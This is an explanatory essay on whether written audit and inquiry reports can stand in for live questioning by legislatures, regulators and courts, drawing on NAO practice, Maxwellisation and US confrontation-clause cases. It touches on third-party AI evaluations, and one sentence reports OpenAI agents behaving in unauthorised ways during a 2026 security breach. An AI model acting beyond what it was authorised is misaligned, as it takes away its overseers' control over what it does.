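# Whether Written Audit Reports Can Substitute for Questioning by Oversight Bodies

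## What a report gives an oversight body and what questioning gives it

An oversight body is a legislative committee or regulator with a duty to scrutinise a government agency, a company or an activity. Its members seldom investigate directly. They work from written reports by auditors, inspectors and outside specialists who have examined the agency or company (the audited body). In the United States, the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 requires committees to watch over the agencies in their field and, for that purpose, to study the reports and data that agencies submit. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named oversight that relies on outsiders "fire alarm" oversight, and oversight in which legislators inspect for themselves "police patrol" oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide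 for members of Congress and their staff, fire alarm oversight is attractive because others can watch more activities, in more depth, than Congress could alone. Legislators then start from existing expert analysis.

Suppose a committee has a two-hundred-page report by outside investigators who spent months on the matter. They chose their words carefully and had time to check dates and figures. The audited body had time to check them too, since it commonly sees a draft and corrects factual errors before publication (a stage known as clearance). A witness in a committee room is unlikely to be as exact, which raises the question of what the committee would gain by calling the investigators in.

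An oversight committee often has no good reason to question witnesses. The Congressional Research Service notes that a telephone call or a public document is enough for some questions, while others have gone to the Supreme Court. Much depends on what kind of report the committee has and what it needs the report for.

### Audits, investigations and AI evaluations

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), a standard from the international organisation of national audit offices, describes auditing as a systematic process of gathering and weighing evidence to decide whether conditions match established criteria, such as a law, a budget or a standard of good practice. An audit involves the auditor, the party responsible for what is being audited, and the intended users, who may include a legislature. A financial audit checks whether accounts are free of material misstatement,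 a compliance audit checks whether an activity followed the rules, and a performance audit checks whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective.

The type of audit affects how much of the report the auditor can be asked to explain under questioning. In a financial audit, the audited body prepares the figures and the auditor gives an opinion on them. In a performance audit, the auditor normally does the measuring too, so much more of the report is the auditor's own work. INTOSAI also distinguishes two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states positively that the subject does or does not comply. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest that it does not comply. A hurried reader can easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance, and even with reasonable assurance, audits "can never provide absolute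 assurance".

Inspectors general (watchdogs within US federal agencies), committee staff and special commissions of outside experts write investigative reports when something has gone wrong. They try to establish who did what, when, and with what knowledge. There may be no agreed standard to judge against, and the findings can depend heavily on which of two witnesses the investigators believed. That judgement may appear in one line of the report, while the reasons for it stay in the working papers (the notes, data and records that support the conclusions).

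AI evaluation reports are newer and less settled. Organisations outside an AI developer, called third-party evaluators, write them after testing the developer's models or examining its practices. In the simplest case, the evaluator gives a model a series of tasks, in biology or computer security for instance, and reports how well it did. The score is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of developers who claim that a model scored "above human average" without clearly defining how expert those humans were.

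*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a full audit, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four levels of audit, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company, perhaps with an attestation, which is a formal statement by the company that a given fact is true. Only at the top level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at the first level and judges the upper two not yet feasible. An evaluator who appears before a committee today may therefore often have to answer that the information came from the company.

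### What a legislature needs and what a regulator needs

Legislators read reports for several purposes. The Congressional Research Service lists, among others, checking that agencies follow the law, gathering information for new legislation, deciding where money should go and drawing public attention to a problem. In 1885, Woodrow Wilson ranked the "informing function" of Congress above its legislative one. If he was even partly right, public questioning has some value when the report already contains every fact, because few members of the public will read the report.

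A regulator usually has a narrower task. It applies existing rules to a particular company and may have to defend its decision on appeal, so it needs facts that bear on those rules and a record of how it weighed them. It often has technical staff and a continuing relationship with the company, and can check the basis for a report's findings in private, so publicity is less useful to it.

A regulator and a legislature may receive different versions of the same report. Brundage and colleagues expect boards, company executives and, in some cases, regulators to get the full text, while outsiders get summaries or redacted versions. A legislature may therefore lack information that a regulator has.

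### Three tests for a substitute

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes much the same sequence in three steps, but adds that a debate "may ensue" after the actor has given its account, so the forum can choose whether to hold one.

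Whether a report can substitute for questioning then breaks up into three tests:

- Does the report supply the facts?
- Can the oversight body test those facts?
- Can it hold someone responsible on the strength of them?

Suppose a surveyor reports damp in the back wall of a house. The buyer can call to ask whether the surveyor took a meter reading or just saw a stain, and whether anyone moved the wardrobe to check behind it. The surveyor can answer those questions. But to find out whether the seller knew about the damp and painted over it, or to get money off the price, the buyer has to talk to the seller.

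A report without errors can still be incomplete or become outdated. It covers only what is within its scope, and Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can substantially influence that scope, along with the timing and the publication of the results. METR, a non-profit evaluator, did not determine when OpenAI learned of its agents' unauthorised behaviour in a 2026 security breach, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. AI companies keep changing their models and the software around them, so a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks.

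An oversight body can test a report's facts without live questioning by asking for the working papers, hiring its own expert or sending a letter. How much it gains from talking to the authors depends on the kind of statement it wants to test. Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist whose typology the Congressional Research Service borrows, sorts congressional oversight reports into findings about past events, evaluations of those events, predictions and recommendations. A long report by outsiders may well contain all four. A reader can check a finding that an email went out on 3 May by looking at the email, but has no such document for a prediction that a safeguard will hold next year. To judge the prediction, the reader needs to know what the authors assumed and how sure they are. If the text is vague about that, the quickest way to find out is to ask them.

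On responsibility, a legislature can cut a budget or amend a law on the basis of a report alone, and a regulator can open a case. But GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), the rulebook of the audit office that serves the US Congress, is meant to produce work "for use in holding" officials accountable, which leaves someone else to hold them accountable. On Bovens's account, the report lacks the actor's own justification, since the auditor is not the actor and can at most pass on what the audited body said. More work by the auditor will not supply that justification, but a signed reply from the head of the audited body might, so even here a hearing is not always necessary.

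### Who can answer which question

The investigators who wrote a report can explain their methods and how confident they are in their findings. They know which records they requested but never received, whom they interviewed, which explanations they considered and dropped, and what changed during clearance. If pressed, they can rank their conclusions. But they cannot answer for the audited body's decisions. If a committee asks why a company continued a test after warning signs appeared, an honest investigator will either repeat what the company's staff said, which is second-hand, or guess. Committee members can mistake either for evidence, especially when the investigator has answered other questions impressively.

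The audited body's staff have first-hand knowledge of their own part in events. An engineer, for example, can describe what was on the screen at two in the morning. But staff seldom know the whole story, they cannot commit the organisation to anything, and they have jobs to protect, so it matters who accompanies them when they are questioned. Under the House of Representatives' rules for depositions (private interviews under oath), a witness may bring a personal lawyer but not the agency's lawyer. The House defends the rule as a way to question witnesses without the agency's representatives in the room. The executive branch argues that the rule is unconstitutional because its own lawyers need to be there to protect privileged information.

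The head of the audited body, whether a minister, an agency director or a chief executive, answers for its decisions, including those made by others, and can promise to change them. Heads often do not know the details, but calling them can still have an effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that expecting to account to committees regularly can noticeably influence agency officials.

An oversight body may be able to question some of the people it invites but not others. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). According to the subcommittee's chairman, OpenAI's chief executive had declined an invitation to the same hearing (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

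### From a letter to a public hearing

Legislatures distinguish written evidence (reports, submissions and written answers) from oral evidence (live answers in public or closed session, sometimes under oath). Oversight bodies have many options between reading a report and holding a public hearing. The Congressional Research Service calls informal contacts between staff, and voluntary compliance with requests for documents and briefings, the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. The table follows congressional usage; other legislatures and regulators have their own variants.

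| Format | Who asks | Oath and record | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Members or staff, by letter | Usually no oath; the answers are the record | Dates, figures, documents |
| Staff briefing | Committee staff | Usually neither oath nor transcript | Learning how the authors worked and what to ask next |
| Transcribed interview | Committee staff and lawyers | Transcript, usually no oath | A long account from a willing witness |
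| Deposition | Committee lawyers or members | Oath, with a transcript or recording | A detailed account that the committee may need to rely on |
| Closed session | Members | Often an oath; release normally takes a majority vote | Sensitive material, allegations about named people |
| Public hearing | Members, often in timed turns | Often an oath; answers given in the open | Explanation and justification before the public |

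Questions sent by letter get exact answers, but the recipient has weeks to draft them. A Senate subcommittee sent OpenAI 16 questions by letter in September 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Legislators also send witnesses written questions after a hearing, called questions for the record, which helps when a witness did not have a figure to hand. If a reply is evasive, following up means sending another letter and waiting again.

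A deposition lets the questioner follow up immediately. In the House, committee lawyers can conduct one with no member present, and the majority and minority sides question the witness in rounds of equal length. According to the Congressional Research Service, depositions spare members from sitting through hours with a witness who turns out to know nothing, may encourage people to speak more candidly because they are private, and let staff check a damaging claim about a third person before anyone repeats it in public. Unlike a transcribed interview, a deposition is taken under oath. But a witness who knowingly lies in an unsworn interview can also face prosecution, because the federal law against false statements covers any investigation that a congressional committee properly authorises.

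Witnesses usually take part in questioning by agreement, but an oversight body may be able to compel them with a subpoena, a legally binding order to attend, testify or produce documents.

Public hearings are the most familiar format but in some ways the least suited to checking a technical report. Members often question witnesses in turns of a fixed length. Senate rules allow testimony with only one senator present, and House rules require only two members. An audited body that thinks the report is wrong has no right to cross-examine its authors and can question them only if the committee allows it. How well the report is tested therefore depends on the members' own questions, and those depend heavily on how well staff have prepared. When a committee wants technical detail, the Congressional Research Service suggests sending witnesses the questions or topics in advance, which helps them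 answer properly and leaves them less room to be vague.

A committee might well learn more about an AI evaluator's report if its technical staff spent an afternoon going through the working papers with the authors than if each member had a few minutes to ask questions at a hearing. But the committee would not learn from that afternoon why the company's chief executive let the testing continue.

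## How audit offices settle findings in writing and answer for them in hearings

In Britain, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government, settles the facts in writing with the department it has examined. The head of that department then answers questions from the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee. The auditor attends but is not the main witness. The report largely replaces questioning about what happened, so the committee can spend its time on why it happened and what the department will do about it.

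The Reserve Forces' and Cadets' Associations are 13 bodies that support Britain's military reserves and cadets. A 2019 review made 80 recommendations about them, including turning them into a single public body. The Public Accounts Committee used an NAO report as the basis for questioning the Ministry of Defence about the associations on 16 June 2025. It published its own report on 5 September, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the series in which the government replies to the committee.

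### Gathering evidence and clearing the draft

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the NAO, has "complete discretion" by law over what to examine, but must take the committee's proposals into account and may not question the merits of government policy. The NAO has a legal right to see a department's records and to have someone explain them. HM Treasury's *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015), a guide for officials facing such scrutiny, also asks departments to volunteer evidence that the auditors did not request but would need for a balanced account.

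The auditors discuss the scope with the department before they start and their emerging findings before they write anything up. HM Treasury wants departments to raise objections at that point. Officials who think the auditors have misread some data should find out why the auditors read it that way and tell the head of the department early.

The next stage is clearance, in which the department by convention sees two drafts and comments on their factual accuracy. The National Audit Office (NAO, 2024) calls these the Finance Director draft and the Accounting Officer draft. An accounting officer is usually a department's most senior civil servant and answers personally to Parliament for its spending. The NAO clears the facts mainly so that Parliament can use the hearing to discuss the issues in the report, which is hard if the department is still disputing the report's accuracy.

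The NAO refused to release the two drafts of a report on government compensation schemes, arguing in a letter that drafts are unfinished and may contain errors. It said that if drafts could become public, audited bodies would hand over as little as possible and outsiders might stop volunteering information. It also feared losing the parliamentary privilege that protects its published reports from legal challenge. These are predictions from an organisation defending its own refusal, but the one about audited bodies is easy to believe.

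Secrecy makes it harder for the committee to interpret the final report. If a paragraph is milder there than in the first draft, the auditors may have corrected a wrong figure, or they may have given in to persistent pressure from the department. Nobody can tell which from the final text alone, but the Comptroller and Auditor General knows, and a committee member can ask.

In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #82 for Public Accounts*, a transcript from the Canadian House of Commons, an MP asked whether the federal industry department had requested changes to an accounting firm's report on Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a publicly funded foundation. Andrew Hayes, the Deputy Auditor General, believed that it had. He did not think this was necessarily a red flag, because his own office also adjusts drafts when audited bodies find factual errors. The MP then asked how anyone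 could accept findings when the people under investigation controlled access to the files. Hayes replied that auditors need confidence in management's integrity, that they test for it, and that they tell Parliament about any problems getting access. He was right that a request for changes proves nothing by itself, but he also called it something to look at, which outsiders cannot do without seeing the drafts.

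Audit offices limit how long clearance of a draft report can take. In the United States, GAO generally gives an agency between 7 and 30 calendar days to comment. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports*, GAO can allow more than 30 days only if the agency shows that it needs the extra time and that the extra time is likely to make the report more accurate. GAO may not hold a report back because an agency has failed to comment. In Canada, the Office of the Auditor General of British Columbia allows up to 10 working days.

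### When the department disputes the facts

HM Treasury regards an open disagreement about facts as a failure on both sides. In its guide, it describes such disagreements as very rare and warns that the committee, the public and the press think they undermine the whole system of scrutiny. If a finance director cannot settle a dispute with the audit team, the accounting officer is supposed to take it to the Comptroller and Auditor General.

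The Comptroller and Auditor General still decides the final text. (An outside evaluator of AI systems may have less control, since Brundage and colleagues say that developers have influence over publication.) If the auditor will not change or remove a disputed statement, the accounting officer should make sure that the report includes the disagreement and the reasons for it next to the statement. HM Treasury also suggests writing to the committee before the hearing to explain the dispute. Members then know which passages to ask about.

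It is unclear why this happens so rarely. The two sides may usually get the facts right together. But both also want to avoid a public dispute, so an auditor might drop a finding that is true but hard to prove.

In British Columbia, the audited body can respond in the report whether or not it agrees. After receiving the final text, it has another 10 working days to write its response, which the auditor publishes with the report. GAO also prefers written comments. If a senior official comments orally instead, GAO writes a summary and asks the official to check it before the report is final. A legislator can therefore learn the agency's position without a hearing.

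British departments leave more of their response for the hearing. HM Treasury advises them only to welcome or note a new NAO report at first, and to save their substantive response for the committee. It also says they should generally not issue their own press notices. An MP who reads only the NAO's report therefore gets the agreed facts but perhaps little of the department's defence. This makes the British hearing harder to replace, but partly because the government has chosen to answer there. A printed response like British Columbia's could give MPs some of that answer.

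### Who answers at the hearing

The Public Accounts Committee has up to 16 members and a chair from the largest opposition party. It leaves the merits of policy to other committees, so it normally questions officials rather than ministers. The main witness is the accounting officer, whose personal responsibility to Parliament dates from 1883. The committee also calls former accounting officers, so civil servants can still be questioned about a failed programme after changing jobs. Officials in charge of particular projects, private contractors and people who use the service may also appear.

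The Comptroller and Auditor General attends every hearing. Members can question the auditor, and the chair may let the auditor question witnesses to clarify a point. The Treasury Officer of Accounts also attends as the government's standing representative.

In March 2026, the Public Accounts Committee (2026) held a hearing on an NAO report about lessons from its financial audits of 2024–25. The witnesses were James Bowler, the Treasury's permanent secretary; a colleague of his from the government's finance function; and Philip Duffy, chief executive of the Environment Agency. The committee's transcript lists Gareth Davies, the Comptroller and Auditor General, as "in attendance", separately from the witnesses.

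This arrangement tests the department well, but the auditor less well. If a witness gives a figure that conflicts with the report, the auditor is there to point it out. But nobody at the hearing has the job of doubting the auditor's methods, because the department has already agreed the facts and the NAO helps the committee write its own report afterwards. If the NAO and the department both missed a mistake during clearance, it will probably go unnoticed at the hearing unless a member or an outside witness spots it.

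In the United States, GAO staff testify, so members can question them directly about their work. Canadian committees question both the auditor and the audited body. Hayes would not discuss preliminary findings while his audit was under way, but he told MPs that his office looked forward to returning at the end with representatives of the department and the foundation. In British Columbia, according to the province's Office of the Auditor General, the committee invites the auditor to present the report and arranges through another government office for the audited body to attend. Members can then put each question to whichever of the two can answer it.

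### What happens after the hearing

According to HM Treasury's guide, the Public Accounts Committee usually publishes its report four to five weeks after a hearing. Two recent reports took longer: the one on the reserves' associations came nearly 12 weeks after its hearing, and the one on the financial audits took nine, going by the dates in the committee's *NAO financial audit insights 2024-25* (2025). Eleven days after the financial audits hearing, the Treasury's permanent secretary wrote to the committee about the inquiry. The committee can receive written evidence after questioning ends and use it in its report alongside the NAO's findings and the witnesses' answers.

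The government then has to reply to each recommendation, giving a target date if it accepts and reasons if it rejects. Another of HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* responds to the committee's request for details of how a new board for the asylum system would settle conflicts between speed, quality and cost. The government agreed, set a target of December 2026 and named the Home Office official accountable for results across the migration and borders system. A committee that does not like the reasons for a rejection can ask for another written answer or call the accounting officer back.

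Twice a year, the government must also report its progress on the recommendations it accepted. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) went back as far as the 2017–19 parliamentary session. Departments can spend years on written follow-up to a committee hearing that may have lasted an afternoon.

### Warning people before a report criticises them

Clearance mainly involves discussion with an organisation. When a report criticises individuals, their careers and reputations are at stake, and British inquiries commonly show them the criticism before publication and let them reply. This is usually called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell. According to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot Inquiry* (2017), Maxwell took legal action after a Department of Trade and Industry inquiry criticised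 him, and a judge remarked that the inquiry should have let him respond first.

An older name for Maxwellisation is "Salmon letters". Dominic Grieve, a former Attorney General, told MPs in the *Iraq Inquiry Debate* (Hansard, 2015) that the two terms mean the same thing. He said the process gives the person a chance to agree or disagree with a criticism, and the inquiry a chance to reconsider it before publishing.

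MPs were debating the matter because the Iraq Inquiry was very late. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, had set it up in 2009 under Sir John Chilcot to examine Britain's part in the Iraq war. It heard about 150 witnesses, went through more than 150,000 government documents and cost roughly £13.1 million. The dates below come from the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee and from Chilcot's testimony in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015).

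| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | Brown announces the inquiry and expects it to take a year |
| 2011 | The inquiry finishes its hearings |
| July 2013 | The inquiry tells some individuals that they will have a chance to respond to criticism |
| October 2013 | Chilcot had hoped to begin Maxwellisation, but has no agreement on which secret documents he can use |
| May 2014 | The inquiry and the government agree principles for releasing the most sensitive documents |
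| September 2014 | They agree the details |
| October 2014 | The inquiry begins sending out draft criticisms |
| Early 2016 | A few people receive further material |
| July 2016 | The inquiry publishes its report |

Maxwellisation can explain at most 21 months of the delay, from October 2014 to July 2016, and Chilcot's team also had to finish and edit the text in that time. The team spent the previous year on declassification, especially of Tony Blair's communications with President George W. Bush. Chilcot refused to send anyone a draft criticism until he knew which evidence he could publish to support it, so Maxwellisation could not begin until declassification was settled.

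Chilcot told the Foreign Affairs Committee that by February 2015, Maxwellisation and its consequences were the only reason he could not publish that March. He had no evidence that anyone was stalling. Sir Jeremy Heywood, the head of the civil service, blamed the breadth of the inquiry's terms of reference. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee considered both explanations, along with declassification and staffing, but did not say how much of the delay each had caused. It concluded that the delay had damaged public confidence in the inquiry.

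Maxwellisation caused delay, but Chilcot later said that it had also alerted his team to relevant documents the team had not seen. In a statement of August 2015, which the New Law Journal quotes, he called the process essential to making the inquiry's conclusions robust. People criticised in a report often know the events better than the investigators do, and they have good reason to look for mistakes. Their checking helps a legislature that means to rely on the report without further questioning, but legislators cannot observe it. Chilcot would not even tell the Foreign Affairs Committee how many people had received draft criticisms, because he thought that others might work out who they were.

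### The review of Maxwellisation

The Treasury Committee, another committee of the House of Commons, also complained about Maxwellisation, which had delayed the financial regulators' report on the 2008 failure of HBOS, a large bank, by 14 months. The committee's *Maxwellisation inquiry* records that in March 2016 it asked Andrew Green QC, a barrister, to review the practice. The committee published his team's review that December.

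The volume of representations in the HBOS review helps explain the delay. The regulators received 1,425 from 35 people and their lawyers, or about 40 per person, according to *Maxwellisation critiquing the critics*, an article by the law firm Allen & Overy. A member of the review team analysed each one, and the more contentious points went to a group of senior regulators. As a result, some criticisms became stronger and some were aimed at people who had not taken part in the first round, so the regulators had to run a second.

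Green and his co-author Fraser Campbell concluded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that the law requires an inquiry to give people a fair opportunity to respond to criticism before it publishes. They also concluded that the inquiry need not offer another opportunity at the end if people had one while it was gathering evidence. Green thought inquiries were going wrong by promising at the outset to show a draft to everyone they might criticise. He wanted the chair to wait for a draft and then contact only those who had not yet had a fair chance to answer.

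He also thought 21 days was enough for most replies, although Ashurst, a law firm, worried that a strict timetable could be unfair. He recommended repealing rules 13 to 15 of the Inquiry Rules 2006, which lay down a rigid warning procedure for some inquiries. Sir Robert Francis, who led the inquiry into failings at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire, had told the review that following rule 15 added about six months to his work.

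Green thought that Maxwellisation had some use and did not usually cause long delays. Of the thirteen report authors who gave him evidence, twelve had used the process, and about ten of those had found it generally helpful for correcting errors and checking their criticisms. Of the ten financial reports he examined, only the HBOS report was disproportionately delayed. He found little sign of lawyers using the process to water reports down. This is a small sample of people judging their own reports, and Green had written one himself, so it cannot settle how much the process improves accuracy. Still, most of these authors thought the process was worth the trouble, even though they had to deal with all the replies.

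Green suspected that the trouble in the HBOS case had begun long before the draft. The regulators seemed to have shown witnesses few of the underlying documents when gathering evidence, and later had to give some witnesses access to 71 of them. If that is right, his advice is much like HM Treasury's advice to departments, which is to have the argument before anyone writes the draft. An investigator who puts a criticism to a witness in an interview, and shows them the relevant documents, has already largely achieved what Maxwellisation is meant to do. The resulting report can spare legislators some questioning because the investigator has already done it.

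The 2018 session also gives a small example of what legislators gain by questioning a witness about a report. Green spent the first few minutes reading out conclusions that members could have read themselves. But when John Mann, an MP, pressed him on how long the HBOS process should have taken, Green would say only "somewhat more quickly". He explained that his team had not audited the HBOS report and could not say precisely what had gone wrong. He also told members that, as far as he knew, the government had not yet built the online library of inquiry procedures he had discussed with it.

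### How many reports get a hearing, and whether it makes a difference

According to HM Treasury's 2015 guide, the NAO produced 65 to 70 value-for-money studies a year, and the Public Accounts Committee based hearings on most of them.

In the United States, GAO probably does not testify about most of its reports. In the 2025 fiscal year, it issued 671 products and testified 46 times, or about once for every 15 products. One testimony can cover several reports, but probably not enough to account for a gap this wide. The ratio is still only a rough guide to how many reports got a hearing, because a committee can question an agency about a GAO report without inviting GAO.

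Figures on results are harder to use. According to HM Treasury's guide, governments accept and try to implement around 90 per cent of the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations. This is the government's own figure, and accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. The figure also covers only the committee's recommendations, so judging what the hearing contributed would require the equivalent figure for NAO reports that the committee did not take up.

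GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) claims $62.7 billion in financial benefits for the year. GAO also counted 1,833 new recommendations and 1,295 improvements to federal programmes that resulted from its recommendations. With only 46 testimonies, GAO's appearances before Congress are unlikely to have led to most of those improvements. Agencies evidently act on many written recommendations without a hearing, although the prospect of one may still influence them. British Columbia's auditor instead tracks the percentage of its recommendations that the legislature's committee endorses. That measures whether legislators agree with the auditor, but an agency could still fail to act on a recommendation the committee has endorsed.

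None of these figures compares recommendations with and without a hearing, and a simple comparison would be misleading because committees choose which reports to hear. Hearings would look useless if committees picked the worst failures, which take longest to fix, and very effective if they picked subjects already in the news, where the department was going to act regardless.

A second problem in the British case is that a hearing comes with the committee's own report, the government's formal reply, target dates and twice-yearly progress reports. If departments then carry out more recommendations, the cause may be the questioning or the deadlines. A better test would compare reports whose planned hearings were cancelled, for example because of an election, with similar reports that had hearings. Until someone does that, nobody can credit the high acceptance rate to hearings. Whether hearings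 inform legislators well is a separate question. A legislature could also demand the written reply and progress reports without holding a hearing, and might get much of the benefit.

### The auditors' case for hearings, and the dispute in Hawaii

Auditors tend to want hearings. In February 2020, Canada's interim Auditor General told MPs that his office always needs the public accounts committee to hold hearings on its reports. He wanted both the department and his own staff to attend, which he thought "would make a big difference" (openparliament.ca, 2020). Hayes likewise called answering a committee's questions after publication a critical part of his office's work. Auditors have an interest in legislators paying attention to their work, but they have a fair point, because a committee can make the person in charge explain in public why a recommended change has not happened.

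Oversight bodies can also end up questioning the auditor. Hawaii's House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate compliance with two of the state auditor's reports. By the time the committee finished in January 2022, it had made 11 recommendations about the auditor's own office, including a new body to oversee the office and further investigations of it, one by the state's Attorney General.

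Les Kondo, the auditor, gave his side in an article for the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. He had testified three times early in the investigation about his findings and how his staff had reached them. The committee then widened its investigation to include his office. According to Kondo, the chair, Representative Della Au Belatti, announced that she would invite him back but never did. He called her accusations, including witness tampering, contrived. He also complained that an investigative committee controls the questions and need not look for opposing views, although state law requires it to hold its hearings fairly and impartially.

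Belatti, by contrast, told the newspaper in remarks Kondo quotes that the committee's work had been valuable for improving the state. She also thought legislation about Kondo and his office was important, but said the "political temperature" would prevent anything productive in that session. Kondo took this as proof that the exercise was political, but she could equally have believed her findings and lacked the votes to act on them. Kondo's article gives only his side, so we cannot tell from it whether the accusations against him were true.

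Kondo mainly complained that the committee had questioned him too little. He would have preferred to answer the accusations in person. The committee had sent him its draft, and his office submitted a detailed written response, so he did get something like Maxwellisation. But he also complained that the final report contained new material, which he could answer only after publication.

Legislators have good reason to check their auditor's work because they rely on it heavily. But under Hawaii's approach, an auditor who expects to become the target may write more cautious reports. Britain's committee largely avoids this danger by treating the auditor as an adviser and keeping party politics out of its work, though as a result it tests the auditor's findings less.

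## When courts and tribunals accept a report without its author

A legislative committee can usually choose whether to question the author of a report. Courts have less freedom, because the losing side can appeal on the ground that the author should have appeared. American judges have therefore had to explain in some detail when a document can take the place of a witness. The defendant in a criminal drug trial can insist on questioning the chemist who tested the drugs, but a person claiming disability benefits can lose because of written reports by doctors who don't attend the hearing.

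A report by an absent author is hearsay, a statement made outside the hearing and offered as proof of what it asserts. The usual objection is that the other side cannot cross-examine the author. There are many exceptions to the rule against hearsay, and the cases below differ mainly in how much the objection matters and who has to address it.

### Laboratory certificates in criminal trials

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives the accused the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". For more than two decades, a court could admit an absent witness's statement if it judged the statement reliable enough. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Crawford v. Washington (2004). Prosecutors can now use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement (roughly, one made with a later trial in mind) only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance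 to cross-examine the witness.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to forensic science in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Boston police arrested Luis Melendez-Diaz and two other men, then found 19 plastic bags hidden in the police car that had taken them to the station. At his trial, prosecutors produced three sworn certificates from a state laboratory, which gave the seized bags' weight and identified their contents as cocaine. The analysts did not testify, and the jury convicted him. The Court held, five to four, that using the certificates without the analysts' testimony violated his right to confront the analysts.

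Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that the certificates served exactly the same function as a witness's testimony in court, since their only purpose under state law was to serve as evidence. Massachusetts had argued that laboratory testing is neutral and that a chemist is unlikely to change a result after seeing the defendant. Scalia accepted that there might be better ways to check a test than cross-examination, but said that the Constitution guarantees cross-examination and a court cannot substitute another method because the evidence looks sound.

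Scalia also doubted that the forensic evidence was so sound. Law enforcement agencies ran most forensic laboratories, and some analysts had reported results of tests they never performed. Invalid forensic testimony had contributed to 60 per cent of the overturned convictions in one study. Scalia thought that a dishonest analyst might reconsider under oath, and that questioning could expose an incompetent one. He cited cases of fraud and error as evidence of the problem, but he had much less evidence that cross-examination catches it. The Court did not need to settle the empirical question of how well live questioning exposes dishonesty, because the defendant had the right to question the analyst either way.

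The certificates were also very short. At trial, Melendez-Diaz did not know which tests the analysts had run, whether the tests were routine, or whether reading the results took any judgement. A longer report could have included this information, but it could not have established whether the analysts were competent or had run the tests at all.

Massachusetts also argued that Melendez-Diaz could have subpoenaed the analysts himself. The Court said this was no substitute, because a subpoena does not help a defendant when the witness fails to appear, and the prosecution is responsible for producing its own witnesses.

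The ruling does not require prosecutors to call everyone who handled the sample. It also allows states to pass "notice-and-demand" laws, under which the prosecution announces that it will use a laboratory report and the defendant loses the right to question the analyst unless he or she demands it within a fixed time. The Court expected little disruption, partly because nearly 95 per cent of convictions come from guilty pleas and partly because many defendants have no interest in disputing that the substance was cocaine.

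### Sending a colleague instead

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the prosecution called the wrong analyst to testify about a blood test. A laboratory had measured Donald Bullcoming's blood alcohol after a crash at 0.21 grams per hundred millilitres, above the 0.16 needed for an aggravated drink-driving charge. On the day of the trial, prosecutors revealed that the analyst who ran the test, Curtis Caylor, was on unpaid leave for a reason they did not disclose. They called his colleague Gerasimos Razatos, who knew the machine and the laboratory's procedures but had neither watched nor reviewed this test. New Mexico's highest court accepted Razatos as a substitute because, in its view, Caylor had merely copied down a number from a machine.

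The Supreme Court disagreed, again by five votes to four. Besides the number, Caylor had certified that the seal on the sample was intact, that the sample matched its paperwork, that he had followed the set procedure, and that nothing had happened that might affect the result. Razatos had no first-hand knowledge of any of this, and he admitted at trial that you cannot know whether a colleague followed the protocol unless you watch. Bullcoming's lawyer also wanted to ask why Caylor was on leave, but Razatos did not know.

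The number itself could have been wrong. The Court mentioned a Colorado laboratory that had produced at least 206 flawed blood-alcohol readings in three years because an analyst had added the wrong amount of a chemical to the samples. The machine had worked as designed. The justices conceded that Caylor probably would not remember one test among so many, but the lawyer could still have asked about his skill, care and honesty.

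Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg suggested a way round the problem, in a part of her opinion that only Scalia joined. New Mexico requires laboratories to keep samples, so Razatos could have tested the blood again and testified about his own result. Repeating the work makes the first author much less important. An oversight body could do the same with an AI evaluation if the tested version of the model is still available, and a second evaluator's result might be more useful than questioning the first. But some work cannot be repeated. Scalia had given autopsies and breath tests as examples, and an investigation of an AI system that the company has since changed may be another.

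Bullcoming left open whether a stand-in may give his own opinion based on the absent analyst's notes. Courts had split on this, with North Carolina and Arizona among those generally allowing it, according to the UNC School of Government's *U.S. Supreme Court Curtails Substitute Analyst Testimony* (2024). In Smith v. Arizona, a drug case, an analyst named Rast had done the tests, but another named Longoni testified. Longoni had taken no part in the testing and based his opinion on Rast's report and notes, as the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* records. He went through Rast's work "item by item by item" and came to the same conclusion, according to *Smith v. Arizona*, an article in the Tennessee Law Review.

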